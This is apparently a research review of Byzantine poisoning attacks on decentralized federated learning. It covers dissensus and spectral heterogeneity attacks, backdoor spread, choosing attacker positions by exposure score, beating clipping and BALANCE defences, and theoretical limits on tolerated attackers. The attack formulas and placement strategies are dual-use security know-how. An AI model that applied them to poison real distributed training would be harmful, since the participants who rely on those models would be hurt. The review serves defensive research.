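The attacker can make a dissensus attack hard to spot by choosing a small ε, which keeps the message close to the victim's own model. Lie He and colleagues contrast it with the zero-sum attack that Jie Peng and Qing Ling published in 2020, which pulls the average towards zero. Zero-sum messages usually have to be far from the victim's model, so they are easier to detect.

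If the attackers use the same ε against every honest node, their pushes cancel out when averaged across the honest nodes, because honest neighbours give each other equal weights. The Dissensus attack then reduces agreement among the honest nodes without changing their average model.

Lie He and colleagues tested the dissensus attack against their own clipping defence, ClippedGossip, on 11 honest nodes in two tightly linked groups with a weak connection between them. As they raised the Byzantine weight from zero to one half, accuracy fell sharply. At the higher weights, the average of all the honest models did worse than the average within either group, a sign that the two groups had settled on different solutions. In another test, on a ring of five honest nodes with the same kind of data, clipping withstood dissensus even though one node had three Byzantine neighbours and only two honest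 ones.

### Splitting the network along its weakest cut

The Dissensus attack accounts for only the next round. Honest nodes keep averaging in later rounds, which removes some patterns of disagreement much faster than others. Gaucher and colleagues designed the spectral heterogeneity attack to strengthen the pattern that lasts longest.

That pattern is the eigenvector e that belongs to μ2, the algebraic connectivity of the honest nodes' network. It usually has positive entries on one side of the network's weakest cut and negative entries on the other. The attack pushes node i in the direction

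a_i = e_i Σ_k e_k y_k

where the sum runs over all honest nodes. The sum measures how far the two sides already differ, and e_i sets the direction and size of the push for node i. The attacker then sends y_i + ζ_i a_i, with ζ_i chosen to do as much damage as the defence allows.

Four honest nodes in a line, with models 4, 2, 2 and 0, show the difference from dissensus. Each node also has a Byzantine neighbour.

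| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Direction of dissensus | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Direction of spectral heterogeneity | +1.71 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −1.71 |

Dissensus pushes node 2 down, because its neighbour at 4 is above it, and produces a zigzag. Spectral heterogeneity pushes the first two nodes up and the last two down, producing a split. If the honest nodes then average once, with weights of 1/3 between neighbours, the zigzag shrinks to a third of its size and the split to about 80%. If the attacker repeats the push every round, the split therefore grows much larger than the zigzag would.

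The attack exploits a weak point in the network, so it has less of an advantage where there is none. On a complete graph, every pattern of disagreement fades at the same rate and no cut is weaker than the others. An earlier version of the work, *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, tested the attack only on a complete graph of 20 nodes. The 2025 paper uses sparse networks, where the choice of direction matters.

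### Two attacks first designed against servers

A Little Is Enough, which Gilad Baruch and colleagues published in 2019, hides the poisoned update within the normal spread of honest ones. For each parameter, the attackers compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values and send

μ − zσ

with a small z. They choose z so that enough honest values lie even further out to form a majority together with the attackers. With 20 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, the attackers need 7 of the 16 honest nodes on their side, which gives a z of about 0.16. Each message looks ordinary, but the bias points the same way every round.

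In inner product manipulation, also from 2019, the attacker sends the server the honest nodes' average gradient multiplied by a small negative number. If a defence accepts this as a normal update, the next training step increases the model's error. The attack is named after the inner product of the combined update and the true gradient, which becomes negative when they point in opposite directions.

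A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation both need changes before they work in gossip training. For the first, Lie He and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ separately for each victim, from the honest models around it. They list three obstacles for the second: the attackers may have different neighbours, nodes send models instead of gradients, and each node forms its own weighted average. Trying to overcome these obstacles led them to develop the dissensus attack.

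Gaucher and colleagues instead start each message from the victim's own model and add a scaled push, as in the spectral heterogeneity attack. The push is the standard deviation of the honest models for A Little Is Enough, and the negative of their mean for inner product manipulation. When the honest nodes nearly agree, their mean is close to the victim's own model, so subtracting part of it shrinks that model. The adapted inner product attack therefore pulls parameters towards zero and no longer reverses a training step.

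Starting from the victim's model matters because the network-wide average can be far from every model in a node's neighbourhood. A defence that discards outliers would then remove a message near that average. Gaucher and colleagues warn that a badly designed attack can therefore make such a defence look better than it is, because training continues as if there were no attacker.

In 2022, He and colleagues tested both adapted attacks on two sparse networks with 9 or 10 honest nodes and 2 attackers. Their clipping defence performed well in every case, but attacks designed for gossip were a harder test.

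### State-override and sandtrap against clipping

In 2023, Raynal and colleagues tested their two attacks on the same clipping defence. Eight honest nodes and one Byzantine node, the attacker, trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits divided among the nodes by class. The tests used two networks. The first was a torus, a grid that wraps around at its edges, where the attacker had four neighbours. The second was a dumbbell, two tightly linked groups joined by a single link, where the attacker was connected to the node at each end of that link.

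Clipping stops an attacker from taking over a node in one round. Suppose two honest nodes both hold 3, and each averages its own value, the other's and the attacker's with equal weight. If the attacker sends −6, plain averaging would move both nodes to 0. If each node instead clips any difference from its own value to at most 1, it treats the message as 2 and moves only to 2.67. The attacker can pull in the same direction again in the next round. When the honest nodes agree with each other, averaging doesn't pull them back, so only their own training steps can counter the attack.

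The attacker's target was a model with every parameter set to zero, which can do no better than guess. The experimenters tried two clipping lengths, the "ideal" length from the proof and a fixed length of 1. The table gives accuracy after 300 epochs.

| | Torus, ideal length | Torus, fixed length | Dumbbell, ideal length | Dumbbell, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.9% | 87.0% | 62.6% | 80.8% |
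| State-override, honest nodes | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Sandtrap, victim | 15.4% | 9.2% | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Sandtrap, other honest nodes | 62.1% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 35.3% |

State-override reduced every honest node to guessing within 150 epochs in all four settings. On the dumbbell with the ideal length, the attacker's neighbours were close to the all-zero model after 30 epochs, and every honest node had practically reached it by epoch 60.

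Surprisingly, the ideal clipping length made the takeover faster. A node computes this length from its distances to its honest neighbours, and the attack drives those neighbours apart. Early in training, this made the length up to 1,000 times what it would have been without an attack, so each poisoned update could do more damage. An attacker could exploit this by first using dissensus to spread the nodes out and then sending more extreme messages.

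The sandtrap worked on its victim, but it was less precise than its description suggests, because the other nodes' accuracy also fell by 19 to 46 percentage points. Some of that loss was intended, since each node held different digits and the others could no longer learn the victim's. On the dumbbell, the victim was also the bridge between the two groups. The three nodes on its side ended at 35.8% accuracy with the ideal length and 24.7% with the fixed length, while the four on the far side reached 48.8% and 45.2%.

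The attacker's messages to the other nodes may also have done harm. In the published formula, the weights left after removing the victim do not add up to 1, so the message is a shrunken version of the average. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the attacker was also pulling these nodes' models towards zero. The results table has no run that only leaves the victim out, which would have separated these causes.

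### Did the defence's theorem cover these tests?

Raynal and colleagues write that their set-up meets all the assumptions of the clipping defence, and they present their results as a failure of the defence despite its proof of robustness. But the convergence theorem by He and colleagues holds only if δ_max is at most some constant times γ². They do not state the constant, but the ratio δ_max/γ² can be calculated for both networks.

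On the torus, each node has four neighbours and gives every model, including its own, a weight of 1/5, so each of the attacker's neighbours has a Byzantine weight of 0.2. The spectral gap without the attacker is 0.4, which makes the ratio of Byzantine weight to squared gap 1.25. He and colleagues give an example of safe conditions with a Byzantine weight of 10% and a gap of 0.35, a ratio of about 0.8. Gaucher and colleagues describe the theorem's hidden constant as demanding, which would put the torus outside the theorem, or at best make it a borderline case.

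The dumbbell network is far from meeting this condition. With Metropolis weights, the Byzantine weight is 1/6, the gap is only about 0.06 and the ratio is about 48. The experiment also broke a simpler condition, that honest neighbours give each other equal weights. Each node divided its weight equally among the models it averaged, so a node at the end of the bridge, with five neighbours, gave an ordinary member of its group less weight than that member gave it. The network also appears to have the same shape as one He and colleagues used to prove that no method can always bring honest nodes close to their true average.

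The runs with a fixed clipping length also fail to meet the theorem's assumption that the length adapts to the distances between models. Gaucher and colleagues note that a constant length cannot satisfy their robustness criterion on any network. Raynal and colleagues did not test the adaptive rule that He and colleagues recommend in practice.

Even if the network of nodes met every condition, the theorem might not rule out this result, because it limits the gradient at the honest nodes' mean model but does not guarantee accuracy. When every parameter in a standard neural network is zero, its internal signals are zero too, so a small change to any one weight does not affect the output. Only the final offsets for the ten digits have a gradient, and it is close to zero when the digits are about equally common. The all-zero model therefore almost satisfies the theorem's definition of convergence,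 even though it is useless. It was also a convenient target for the attacker, because the honest nodes' combined training steps do little to move away from it.

In the experiments, an attacker can completely defeat the defence on small, sparse networks where the data differs greatly between nodes. These conditions are plausible in practice, but the proof does not cover them, so the results don't refute the theorem.

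### Which attack does the most damage?

In the most direct comparison, made in 2025, Gaucher and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 26 honest nodes, split into two fully connected groups of 13 with fewer links between the groups. Each honest node had between 1 and 11 Byzantine neighbours. The attackers used the spectral heterogeneity, dissensus, A Little Is Enough or inner product manipulation attack, and searched separately for the most damaging strength against each victim.

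The honest nodes used one of four defences: He and colleagues' clipping with its practical adaptive rule, two methods that discard outlying models, and a new clipping rule that Gaucher and colleagues designed. Against the first three defences, the spectral heterogeneity attack disrupted training more than the dissensus or A Little Is Enough attacks did. The new clipping rule resisted all the attacks well.

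This is good evidence that an attacker gains by exploiting the shape of the network, at least when the network has an obvious weak point. Spectral heterogeneity specifically targets networks like this one, with two groups that have fewer links between them. The learning results also come from a single run per setting, and the same researchers designed both the most successful attack and defence.

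How harmful an attack appears also depends on how damage is measured. The main comparison uses training loss, the error on the training data. In a second test, on small colour photographs, Gaucher and colleagues reported accuracy separately because changes in the loss did not always affect it, particularly under the spectral heterogeneity and dissensus attacks. Nodes can have different parameters and still classify most images correctly. The comparison did not include state-override, so it does not show which attack is worst overall.

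### How much does the attacker need to know?

Raynal and colleagues themselves call an all-knowing attacker very unlikely in practice. But the attacks differ in how much knowledge they use.

State-override requires knowing only the models that the victim averages and the weight it gives each one. He et al. say that dissensus requires knowledge of the whole network, but their formula uses only this local information. Spectral heterogeneity does require knowledge of the whole network, because the eigenvector and the sum in its formula both depend on every honest node.

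An attacker that doesn't know how the network is connected can sometimes work out who the victim's neighbours are. In the method Pasquini and colleagues describe, the attacker tries different subsets of its own neighbours, averages the models they sent in the previous round, and compares each average with the victim's new message. With the right subset, the two differ only by the victim's latest training step, which is small. This works only if the attacker is linked to all of the victim's neighbours.

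Timing is another obstacle, because the attacker can cancel this round's models exactly only if it sees them before sending its own. If all nodes must send at the same time, the attacker can use the previous round's models instead, since models change little between rounds. In a small test with plain averaging, Pasquini and colleagues found that this attacker still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model, and close to 100% by the end of training.

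Raynal and colleagues' attacker needed to know models that it couldn't receive over its own links. On the torus, each of its neighbours also averaged models from two honest nodes that the attacker had no link to. On the dumbbell, each bridge node had three such neighbours. A real attacker would need accomplices next to those nodes, some way to intercept their messages, or good guesses about their models. The experiments therefore don't show what a single attacker with ordinary access could do on these networks.

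Secure aggregation would make the attacks harder, because an attacker couldn't read the individual models it needs to cancel. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that two colluding nodes can get around this. If one receives a sum that includes another node's model and the other receives the same sum without it, they can subtract the second sum from the first to recover that model.

### Attacks with other aims or less knowledge

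Some attackers aim to end up with a better model than their neighbours, rather than to ruin training. Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, give the example of banks that train a fraud detector together, where some want an advantage over the rest. The selfish nodes share honest models among themselves and send each of the others a model calculated to keep the victim's new model close to the one it trained itself, but far from what honest averaging would have produced. The victim keeps learning from its own data, so its updates remain useful to the attackers, but it gains little from anyone else.

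When 30% of the nodes were selfish, their models were at least 11% more accurate than the honest nodes' models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Every node was connected to every other, so the selfish nodes received every honest model through the normal protocol.

*DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers know much less. They see only the models they have trained themselves, which is a stricter limit than gossip training imposes, since a node always receives its neighbours' models. The attackers pool their models and use an eigenvector to find the main pattern of variation among the parameters. They then reverse the sign of every parameter, add a correction along that pattern and average the results. For the largest 10% of parameters, they restore the unaveraged values so that averaging does not weaken the attack.

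The experiments tested the attack with 10 nodes, 4 of them malicious, on three image datasets, three network shapes and four aggregation rules. The measure was the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and is 1 for a perfect model. On a complete graph with plain averaging, the honest nodes' average score on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.02, while three older attacks left it at 0.67 or higher.

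In Feng and colleagues' results, their attack did best in 26 of 36 combinations, although they write that it always did. On a ring with Krum, for example, the older Min-Max attack reduced the score on clothing images to 0.45, compared with 0.77 for theirs. The other three attacks tested all came from server-based training, so the test doesn't show how theirs compares with dissensus or spectral heterogeneity. All the nodes also held the same kind of data, and training lasted only 10 rounds.

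*PoCQ* (2026) sorts model-poisoning attacks by how much the attacker knows during a round. The attack requiring the least knowledge is the blind attack, in which the attacker alters its own update without considering anyone else's. The paper also describes bad-mouthing, which targets the nodes' joint checks of each other's contributions rather than the model. Adding such checks to gossip training therefore gives a dishonest node something else to attack.

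Like Gabrielli and Tolomei's work, *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) deals with which nodes an attacker should control.

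## How far does a poisoned update travel, and does the attacker's position matter?

A poisoned update can reach nodes that have no link to the attacker, because an honest node that averages it into its own model sends the result to its neighbours. Under plain averaging, an attacker who repeats the same push every round eventually moves every model in the network, while a backdoor tends to weaken with each link it crosses. The attacker's position therefore matters most for backdoors, especially in networks where a few nodes have most of the links.

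### How honest nodes spread a backdoor

After averaging, an honest node's model contains a share of every model it received, including any poisoned ones. The node trains this averaged model on its own data and sends it to all its neighbours, which have no more reason to reject it than any other honest message.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, measured how far a backdoor spreads. Sixteen nodes, one of them an attacker, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 by plain averaging, with three neighbours each. The attacker's neighbours picked up the backdoor first, and their models eventually gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 80% of images with the trigger. The other honest nodes followed later and reached about 60%. At most nine of the 15 honest nodes can be within two links of the attacker in such a network, so the backdoor could reach at least six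 only by passing through two or more other honest nodes.

Rejecting malicious updates slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. Its average success rate still reached 55% when honest nodes rejected half of those updates, and 34% when they rejected three quarters. The backdoor also persisted after the attacker stopped at round 100. Its success rate fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds, and it rose again quickly when the attack resumed.

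### Adding up the drift

In September 2026, Gabrielli and Tolomei published a simple model that uses only the mixing matrix to estimate how far poison spreads. It compares a training run with attackers to one without them, using the same starting models, data and random choices. A node's drift is the difference between its models in the two runs. Each attacker adds a push of size α to the model it sends, always in the same direction. All drift is then in that direction, so a single number, D_i(t), gives node i's drift after t rounds.

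Let B_i be 1 if node i is an attacker and 0 if it is honest. In each round, the nodes average the existing drift along with everything else in their models, and the attackers' new pushes arrive with the attackers' mixing weights:

D(t+1) = W D(t) + α W B

For an honest node i, entry i of WB is its Byzantine weight. There is no drift at the start, so D(1) = αWB and D(2) = α(WB + W²B). After T rounds,

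D(T) = α(W + W² + … + W^T)B

The entry of W^t in row i and column k is the total weight, over all possible routes, with which a push from node k reaches node i after t rounds. Gabrielli and Tolomei's exposure score, Byzantine Placement Influence, is D(T) with α set to 1, averaged over the honest nodes.

On the four-node ring, where all weights are 1/3, suppose that node 4 is the attacker and adds 1 to its message every round.

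| Rounds completed | Nodes 1 and 3 (the attacker's neighbours) | Node 2 (the far node) | Node 4 (the attacker) | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 22/27 | 4/9 | 25/27 | 56/81 |

In the second round, node 1 averages its own drift of 1/3, node 2's drift of 0 and the attacker's message, which is now 1/3 + 1, and gets 5/9. Node 2 averages its own 0 with 1/3 from each of its honest neighbours and gets 2/9. The exposure score after two rounds is 4/9. Node 2 has already drifted two-fifths as far as node 1, although it receives no messages from the attacker.

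The drift of all four nodes adds up to exactly 1 after the first round, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. These totals would be the same wherever the attacker was, because every column of W sums to 1. The attacker's position affects only how the drift is divided between the honest models and the attacker's own.

This explains why some positions are better for an attacker than others. Under Metropolis weights, a leaf attached to a well-connected hub keeps most of each push for that round, while the hub passes on most of its push if none of its neighbours has more links than it does. Neighbouring attackers also send part of their pushes to each other. With two attackers on the four-node ring, the honest nodes' average drift after two rounds is 1.11 if the attackers are on opposite sides and 0.78 if they are neighbours.

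A badly placed attacker's poison takes longer to spread, but it still reaches every node. Once the pushes have spread evenly, each round adds α times the number of attackers, divided by the number of nodes, to every node's drift. After 30 rounds on the small ring, the average drift is about 15.1 with opposite attackers and 14.8 with adjacent ones, a difference of less than 3%. Position matters for longer in networks with a small spectral gap, because poison takes longer to even out.

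### Choosing hubs or spreading out

Before the exposure score, researchers had tried two simpler strategies, which were to control the best-connected nodes or to keep the attackers far apart.

In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), Syros, Yar and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 60 nodes, 3 of them attackers. They picked the attackers at random or by measures of importance, such as the number of links or PageRank, which ranks a node highly if other highly ranked nodes link to it. Each attacker put the trigger on half of its training images and multiplied its update by ten before sending it. When the models had reached 90–93% accuracy on clean images, the backdoor was generally about twice as successful with well-connected attackers as with random ones. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor was highly successful wherever the attackers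 were, so their position had affected how quickly it took hold.

Syros and colleagues also found that scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links, were the most vulnerable of the three types they tested. But nodes in their scale-free network had 19 neighbours on average, compared with 12 and fewer than 6 in the others, so the extra links could explain the result just as well as the hubs.

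In *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*, Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023) argued for spreading attackers across the network. Their method gives each node a region of its closest nodes. It picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the node whose region overlaps least with those of the attackers already chosen. The attackers altered their own training images to increase the model's error.

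In networks where nodes are scattered over a square and linked to those nearby, this method reduced the honest nodes' accuracy to 19.6%, compared with 22.3% for randomly placed attackers. Choosing the most central nodes left accuracy at 34.8%. Central nodes in such a network tend to be close together, so attackers placed there affect the same neighbours and leave distant regions alone. In random graphs, where most nodes have similar numbers of links and are only a few links apart, all the strategies worked about equally well.

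*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, a longer version of the work, weakened the case for spreading attackers out. Spread-out attackers still did their damage sooner than randomly placed ones, but their advantage shrank to less than one percentage point of final accuracy (20.6% against 21.4%, where lower means more damage). In networks that grow by attaching new nodes to popular ones, the most central attackers did best, so no strategy was best for every network.

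### Five attackers among fifty nodes

Gabrielli and Tolomei compared these strategies with choosing attackers by exposure score. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 nodes out of 50, so they did not try every combination. Their method needs no training runs. It adds attackers one at a time, each time picking the node that raises the score most, and then swaps attackers for honest nodes until no single swap raises the score further.

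The experiments used six types of network with 50 nodes, 5 of them attackers. Nodes had four to five neighbours on average, so differences in the number of links can't explain much of the result. The nodes trained a digit classifier on MNIST for 30 rounds by plain averaging, and each test was repeated with five random seeds.

The first attack was a steady push, as in the model. Every round, each attacker added the same random vector to its message, scaled to 64 times the length of its own parameter vector when the attack began. Such a message would be easy to spot, but these nodes didn't check. In the second attack, a backdoor, the attackers put a small white square on a fifth of their images, labelled those images as zeros and otherwise trained normally. In the table, accuracy loss is in percentage points, and backdoor success is the average share of images with the square that honest nodes'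 models classified as zeros.

| Network | Accuracy loss, random | Accuracy loss, best score | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, most links | Backdoor, far apart | Backdoor, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tight groups | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Ten tight groups, more links between them | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
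| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Scattered nodes, linked to those nearby | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

Choosing attackers by score rather than at random increased the accuracy loss by about 30% on average across the six networks, but increased backdoor success by more than 80%. The largest gain was in the core-and-periphery network, which has 10 well-connected nodes and 40 with few links. Five random attackers usually fall mostly among the 40. The backdoor succeeded on 17.0% of triggered images in this network with random attackers and 60.6% with attackers chosen by score, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds.

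The simpler strategies each worked in only some of the networks. Choosing the nodes with the most links was effective in the scale-free, community and core-periphery networks, where its results were too close to the exposure score's to distinguish clearly with five seeds. It did no better than random choice in the network of scattered nodes or in the two networks of tight groups, where every node has a similar number of links. Spreading the attackers out had roughly the opposite pattern. The exposure score's main advantage is that it works in all six networks, so no one has to decide which strategy fits.

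### Why a backdoor fades and a steady push builds up

The linear model assumes that training never removes drift. This may be roughly true for a push in a random direction, since many changes to a network's parameters barely affect its training error, so training does little to reverse them. A backdoor is more fragile, because honest nodes keep training on clean images and gradually overwrite it.

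Training can limit how far poison travels even if it overwrites the drift slowly. Suppose a long ring has all weights equal to 1/3 and one attacker that never stops, and each node's training removes 10% of its drift every round. The drift then settles into a stable pattern in which each further link reduces it by about 43%. Five links beyond the attacker's neighbour, about 6% of that neighbour's drift is left. If training removes 1% per round, each link reduces the drift by about 16%. If training removes nothing, the drift keeps growing at every node.

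Gabrielli and Tolomei saw this kind of fading when they put one backdoor attacker on a ring. The backdoor survived for only a few links on either side. *DBA-DFL* (2025) uses the same effect to estimate how many links separate two attackers, based on the strength of the backdoor over the first 100 epochs. When the attackers were far apart, the signal was too weak to distinguish from that of a non-attacking node.

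Experiments on how the number of links affects a backdoor appear to disagree. In *CACTUS*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained a speech recognizer to classify any recording containing a cough as the word "stop". With ten nodes, three of them attackers, the backdoor succeeded on 15% of triggered recordings on a ring, 44% in random networks with an average of four neighbours per node, 55% with six, and 51% when every node was linked to every other. These figures are averages over nine ways of combining models, most of them defences. In Bouchiha and colleagues' tests without a defence, the backdoor was most successful on the ring, where its success rate peaked at 97.8%, compared with a peak of 65.3% in a network of 50 nodes with ten neighbours each.

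Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the two studies measured. Feng and Stiller averaged the success rate over all honest nodes, while Bouchiha and colleagues used the highest rate at any honest node. In Bouchiha and colleagues' set-up, a node gives half of the weight to its neighbours combined, so each neighbour gets 25% on a ring but only 5% in a network with ten neighbours per node. An attacker on a ring can therefore ruin the models next to it while hardly affecting those further away. The tasks and attacks also differed, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

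A backdoor can also weaken as the number of nodes grows. When Feng and Stiller increased the number of nodes from 10 to 50, still with 30% attackers and every node linked to every other, the backdoor's success rate on the speech task fell from 51% to 6%. It did not fall on a task that used a much smaller model to detect malware from a device's behaviour (26% with 10 nodes and 30% with 50). Feng and Stiller suggest that differences between the nodes' models hinder the spread of poison when the models are large. Gabrielli and Tolomei's digit classifier has only about 100,000 parameters, so their backdoor results may overstate how far the same attack would spread in larger models.

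### Uneven data, failing links and partial knowledge

All 50 nodes in Gabrielli and Tolomei's main experiments held the same mix of digits. When Piaseczny and colleagues gave each node only a few classes of images, the differences between placement strategies shrank, partly because the models were already inaccurate before the attack.

For backdoors, the effect of uneven data depends on the attack. Syros and colleagues found that uneven data made their backdoor more successful, because fewer honest nodes had enough correctly labelled examples of each class to counter the attackers' enlarged updates. Feng and Stiller, whose attackers did not enlarge their updates, found that very uneven data reduced the success of their speech backdoor from 51% to 11%. It also reduced accuracy on clean recordings from 96% to 65%, which makes it a poor defence. *DICE* (2025) takes the data itself into account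 by measuring how a single training example at one node changes the error of that node and others as models pass between them.

The exposure score also assumes that the attacker knows every link and that the links never change, but attackers may not need this much knowledge. Syros and colleagues limited one attacker to a view of 20% of the network, and its backdoor still succeeded on 98% of triggered images by the end of training, compared with 99% for an attacker that saw the whole network. Since randomly placed attackers also did well by then, this mostly confirms that a poorly placed attacker can succeed given enough time.

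Planning where to place attackers works less well when the network changes unexpectedly. Piaseczny and colleagues chose attackers with a refined method that can move a spread-out attacker to a better-connected neighbour, then removed some nodes and links before training. In networks of scattered nodes, the attack reduced honest nodes' accuracy to 21.9% when few nodes and links failed, but only to 27.6% when many did, although the method remained one of the two most damaging strategies. In sparse networks built around popular nodes, randomly placed attackers did more damage than planned ones in all but the mildest case, possibly because removing a few links can split such a network into separate pieces.

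### Defences tested against badly placed attackers

If an attacker's position can triple the success of a backdoor, an experiment with badly placed attackers can make a weak defence look strong. Gabrielli and Tolomei checked this for BALANCE, a defence that Minghong Fang and colleagues published in 2024. A node using BALANCE accepts a neighbour's model only if that model is close enough to its own, and the allowed distance shrinks during training.

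They recreated two of the 20-node networks from the original evaluation, each with 4 attackers in the original positions, and ran their white-square backdoor. It succeeded on 39.2% of triggered images in a random network and 16.0% on a ring. When they changed only the attackers' positions, choosing those with the best exposure score, success rose to 99.8% in the random network and 82.4% on the ring. A steady push, this time only 2.5 times the length of the attacker's parameter vector, did increasing damage over 300 rounds from the optimized positions but little from the original ones.

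The backdoor was sometimes more effective against BALANCE than against plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest that rejecting some models gives the malicious ones that pass the check more influence. The weights in their set-up make this plausible. Each node gives a combined weight of 75% to the models it accepts. On a ring, an attacker's model therefore gets 37.5% if the node accepts both neighbours' models, and 75% if it rejects the honest one. Under plain averaging with Metropolis weights, it would get 33%.

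Few earlier evaluations chose the attacker's position to benefit the attacker. He et al. attached Byzantine nodes to randomly chosen honest ones in some tests and placed them by hand in others. Jia et al. made the last-numbered nodes selfish, which is harmless on a complete graph, where all positions are equivalent, but arbitrary on the sparser random network they also tried. In one test, Gaucher et al. instead gave every honest node exactly four Byzantine neighbours, so no honest node was protected by a lucky position.

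Gabrielli and Tolomei derived their score for plain averaging, so the positions chosen with it may not be the most damaging ones in a network that uses a defence. The success rates against BALANCE are therefore a lower limit on what a well-placed attacker could achieve in those two networks.

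## How many dishonest neighbours can any method tolerate?

When every node is linked to every other, a method can work only if fewer than one third of the nodes are Byzantine. In sparser networks, the limit depends on how well the honest nodes are connected. If they form two groups with only one link between them, a single attacker with two links can mislead any method. A 2025 theorem expresses the limit in terms of μ2, the algebraic connectivity of the honest nodes' network. No guarantee based on μ2 can hold once the Byzantine weight reaches μ2/2, and the best practical rule is guaranteed to work up to half that limit.

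### One third of a complete network

Three nodes are enough to show where the one-third limit comes from. All three are linked to each other, and one is Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which. Each node holds a number, and the method should move the honest nodes towards their average.

Suppose node A holds 0 and receives 0 from B and 1 from C. If C is the attacker, the honest nodes already agree and A should stay at 0. If B is the attacker, the honest average is 0.5 and A should move. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to stay, because moving could break an agreement between honest nodes. For the same reason, a node that holds 1 and receives 1 from one neighbour and 0 from the other has to stay at 1.

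Suppose A holds 0, B holds 1 and C is the attacker. C sends 0 to A and 1 to B, so both keep their values however many rounds they run. A could ask B what C sent to B, but a lying B would give the same answer as an honest one.

This is the smallest case of a proof by Gaucher and colleagues. Replacing each node with a group of f nodes extends it to f attackers among 3f nodes. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, state the classical limit for n nodes as n ≥ 3f + 1, so 4 nodes can tolerate one attacker and 100 nodes can tolerate 33. The limit assumes that messages are unsigned, so nodes can't prove to each other what a third node sent them.

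With an honest server, the limit is one half, because each node sends only one message and can't contradict itself. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues prove in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) that any robust aggregation rule needs n > 2f, where n is the number of nodes and f is the number that are Byzantine. They also show that Byzantine nodes can do damage well below this limit. In the worst case, the squared error of any rule is at least f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance, which is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. This lower bound is one eighth of the variance with 10% Byzantine nodes, three quarters with 30%, and four and a half times the variance with 45%.

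### A single attacker with two links

In a sparse network, an attacker can do much more damage with far fewer nodes. The proof by He and colleagues uses two cliques, groups in which every node is linked to every other. Suppose cliques A and B have 100 honest nodes each, with one link between them, and a single Byzantine node has one link to each clique. Every honest node holds either 0 or 1, and all the nodes in A hold 0.

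Clique A has two links to the outside, one to B and one to the attacker, but it doesn't know which is which. The proof compares two possible worlds:

- In the first world, all the nodes in B hold 0, so the true average is 0. The attacker pretends to be part of another clique of 100 nodes, all holding 1.
- In the second world, all the nodes in B hold 1, so the true average is 0.5. The attacker pretends to be part of a clique whose nodes all hold 0.

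In both worlds, A sees one clique at 0 and another at 1, so any method must give A the same result in both. The correct value is 0 in the first world and 0.5 in the second. The best compromise is therefore 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in both. More rounds or larger cliques do not reduce this error.

The usual measures show little sign of the danger. The attacker is one of 201 nodes and holds two of the network's 9,903 links, and under Metropolis weights its neighbours give it a weight of at most about 1%. The weak point is the connection between the honest groups, whose μ2 is only about 0.02.

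The proof relies on two further conditions. First, the attacker must be able to invent a whole clique, which would be harder if every node had a reliable list of members. Second, honest nodes must be able to hold very different values. If A knew that all honest nodes held nearly the same value, it could rule out the second world and ignore the clique at 1. In training, an attacker can therefore hide more easily when nodes hold different kinds of data.

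### Older conditions on the network

Control theorists had already asked which networks let honest nodes agree despite attackers. Their best-known answer uses a property called r-robustness, found in a 2013 paper by LeBlanc and colleagues. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its group.

The matching defence is trimming. If each honest node has at most F Byzantine neighbours, each honest node discards up to F values above its own and up to F below, then averages the rest. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) show in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* that trimming always leads to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A node with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group still has at least one outside value left after it discards 2F. A Byzantine value survives trimming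 only if it lies between two honest values, so it has no more effect than some mixture of them.

Having many links does not guarantee that a network is robust. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two cliques of equal size in which each node has exactly one link to the other clique. With 20 nodes, each has ten neighbours, and an attacker would have to remove ten nodes to cut the network in two. But the network is only 1-robust. If one clique holds 0 and the other holds 1, every node sees a single value from the other clique and discards it as extreme, so the cliques never agree, even without an attacker.

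According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), for every F there is a 2F-robust network on which trimming fails, so the requirement of 2F + 1 can't be relaxed to 2F for every network. Nodes that know the layout of the whole network can instead send a value along several routes and compare the copies. This needs only 2F + 1 routes with no nodes in common, which is a weaker condition than (2F + 1)-robustness. The survey describes the stronger condition as a trade-off for a method that is practical to compute.

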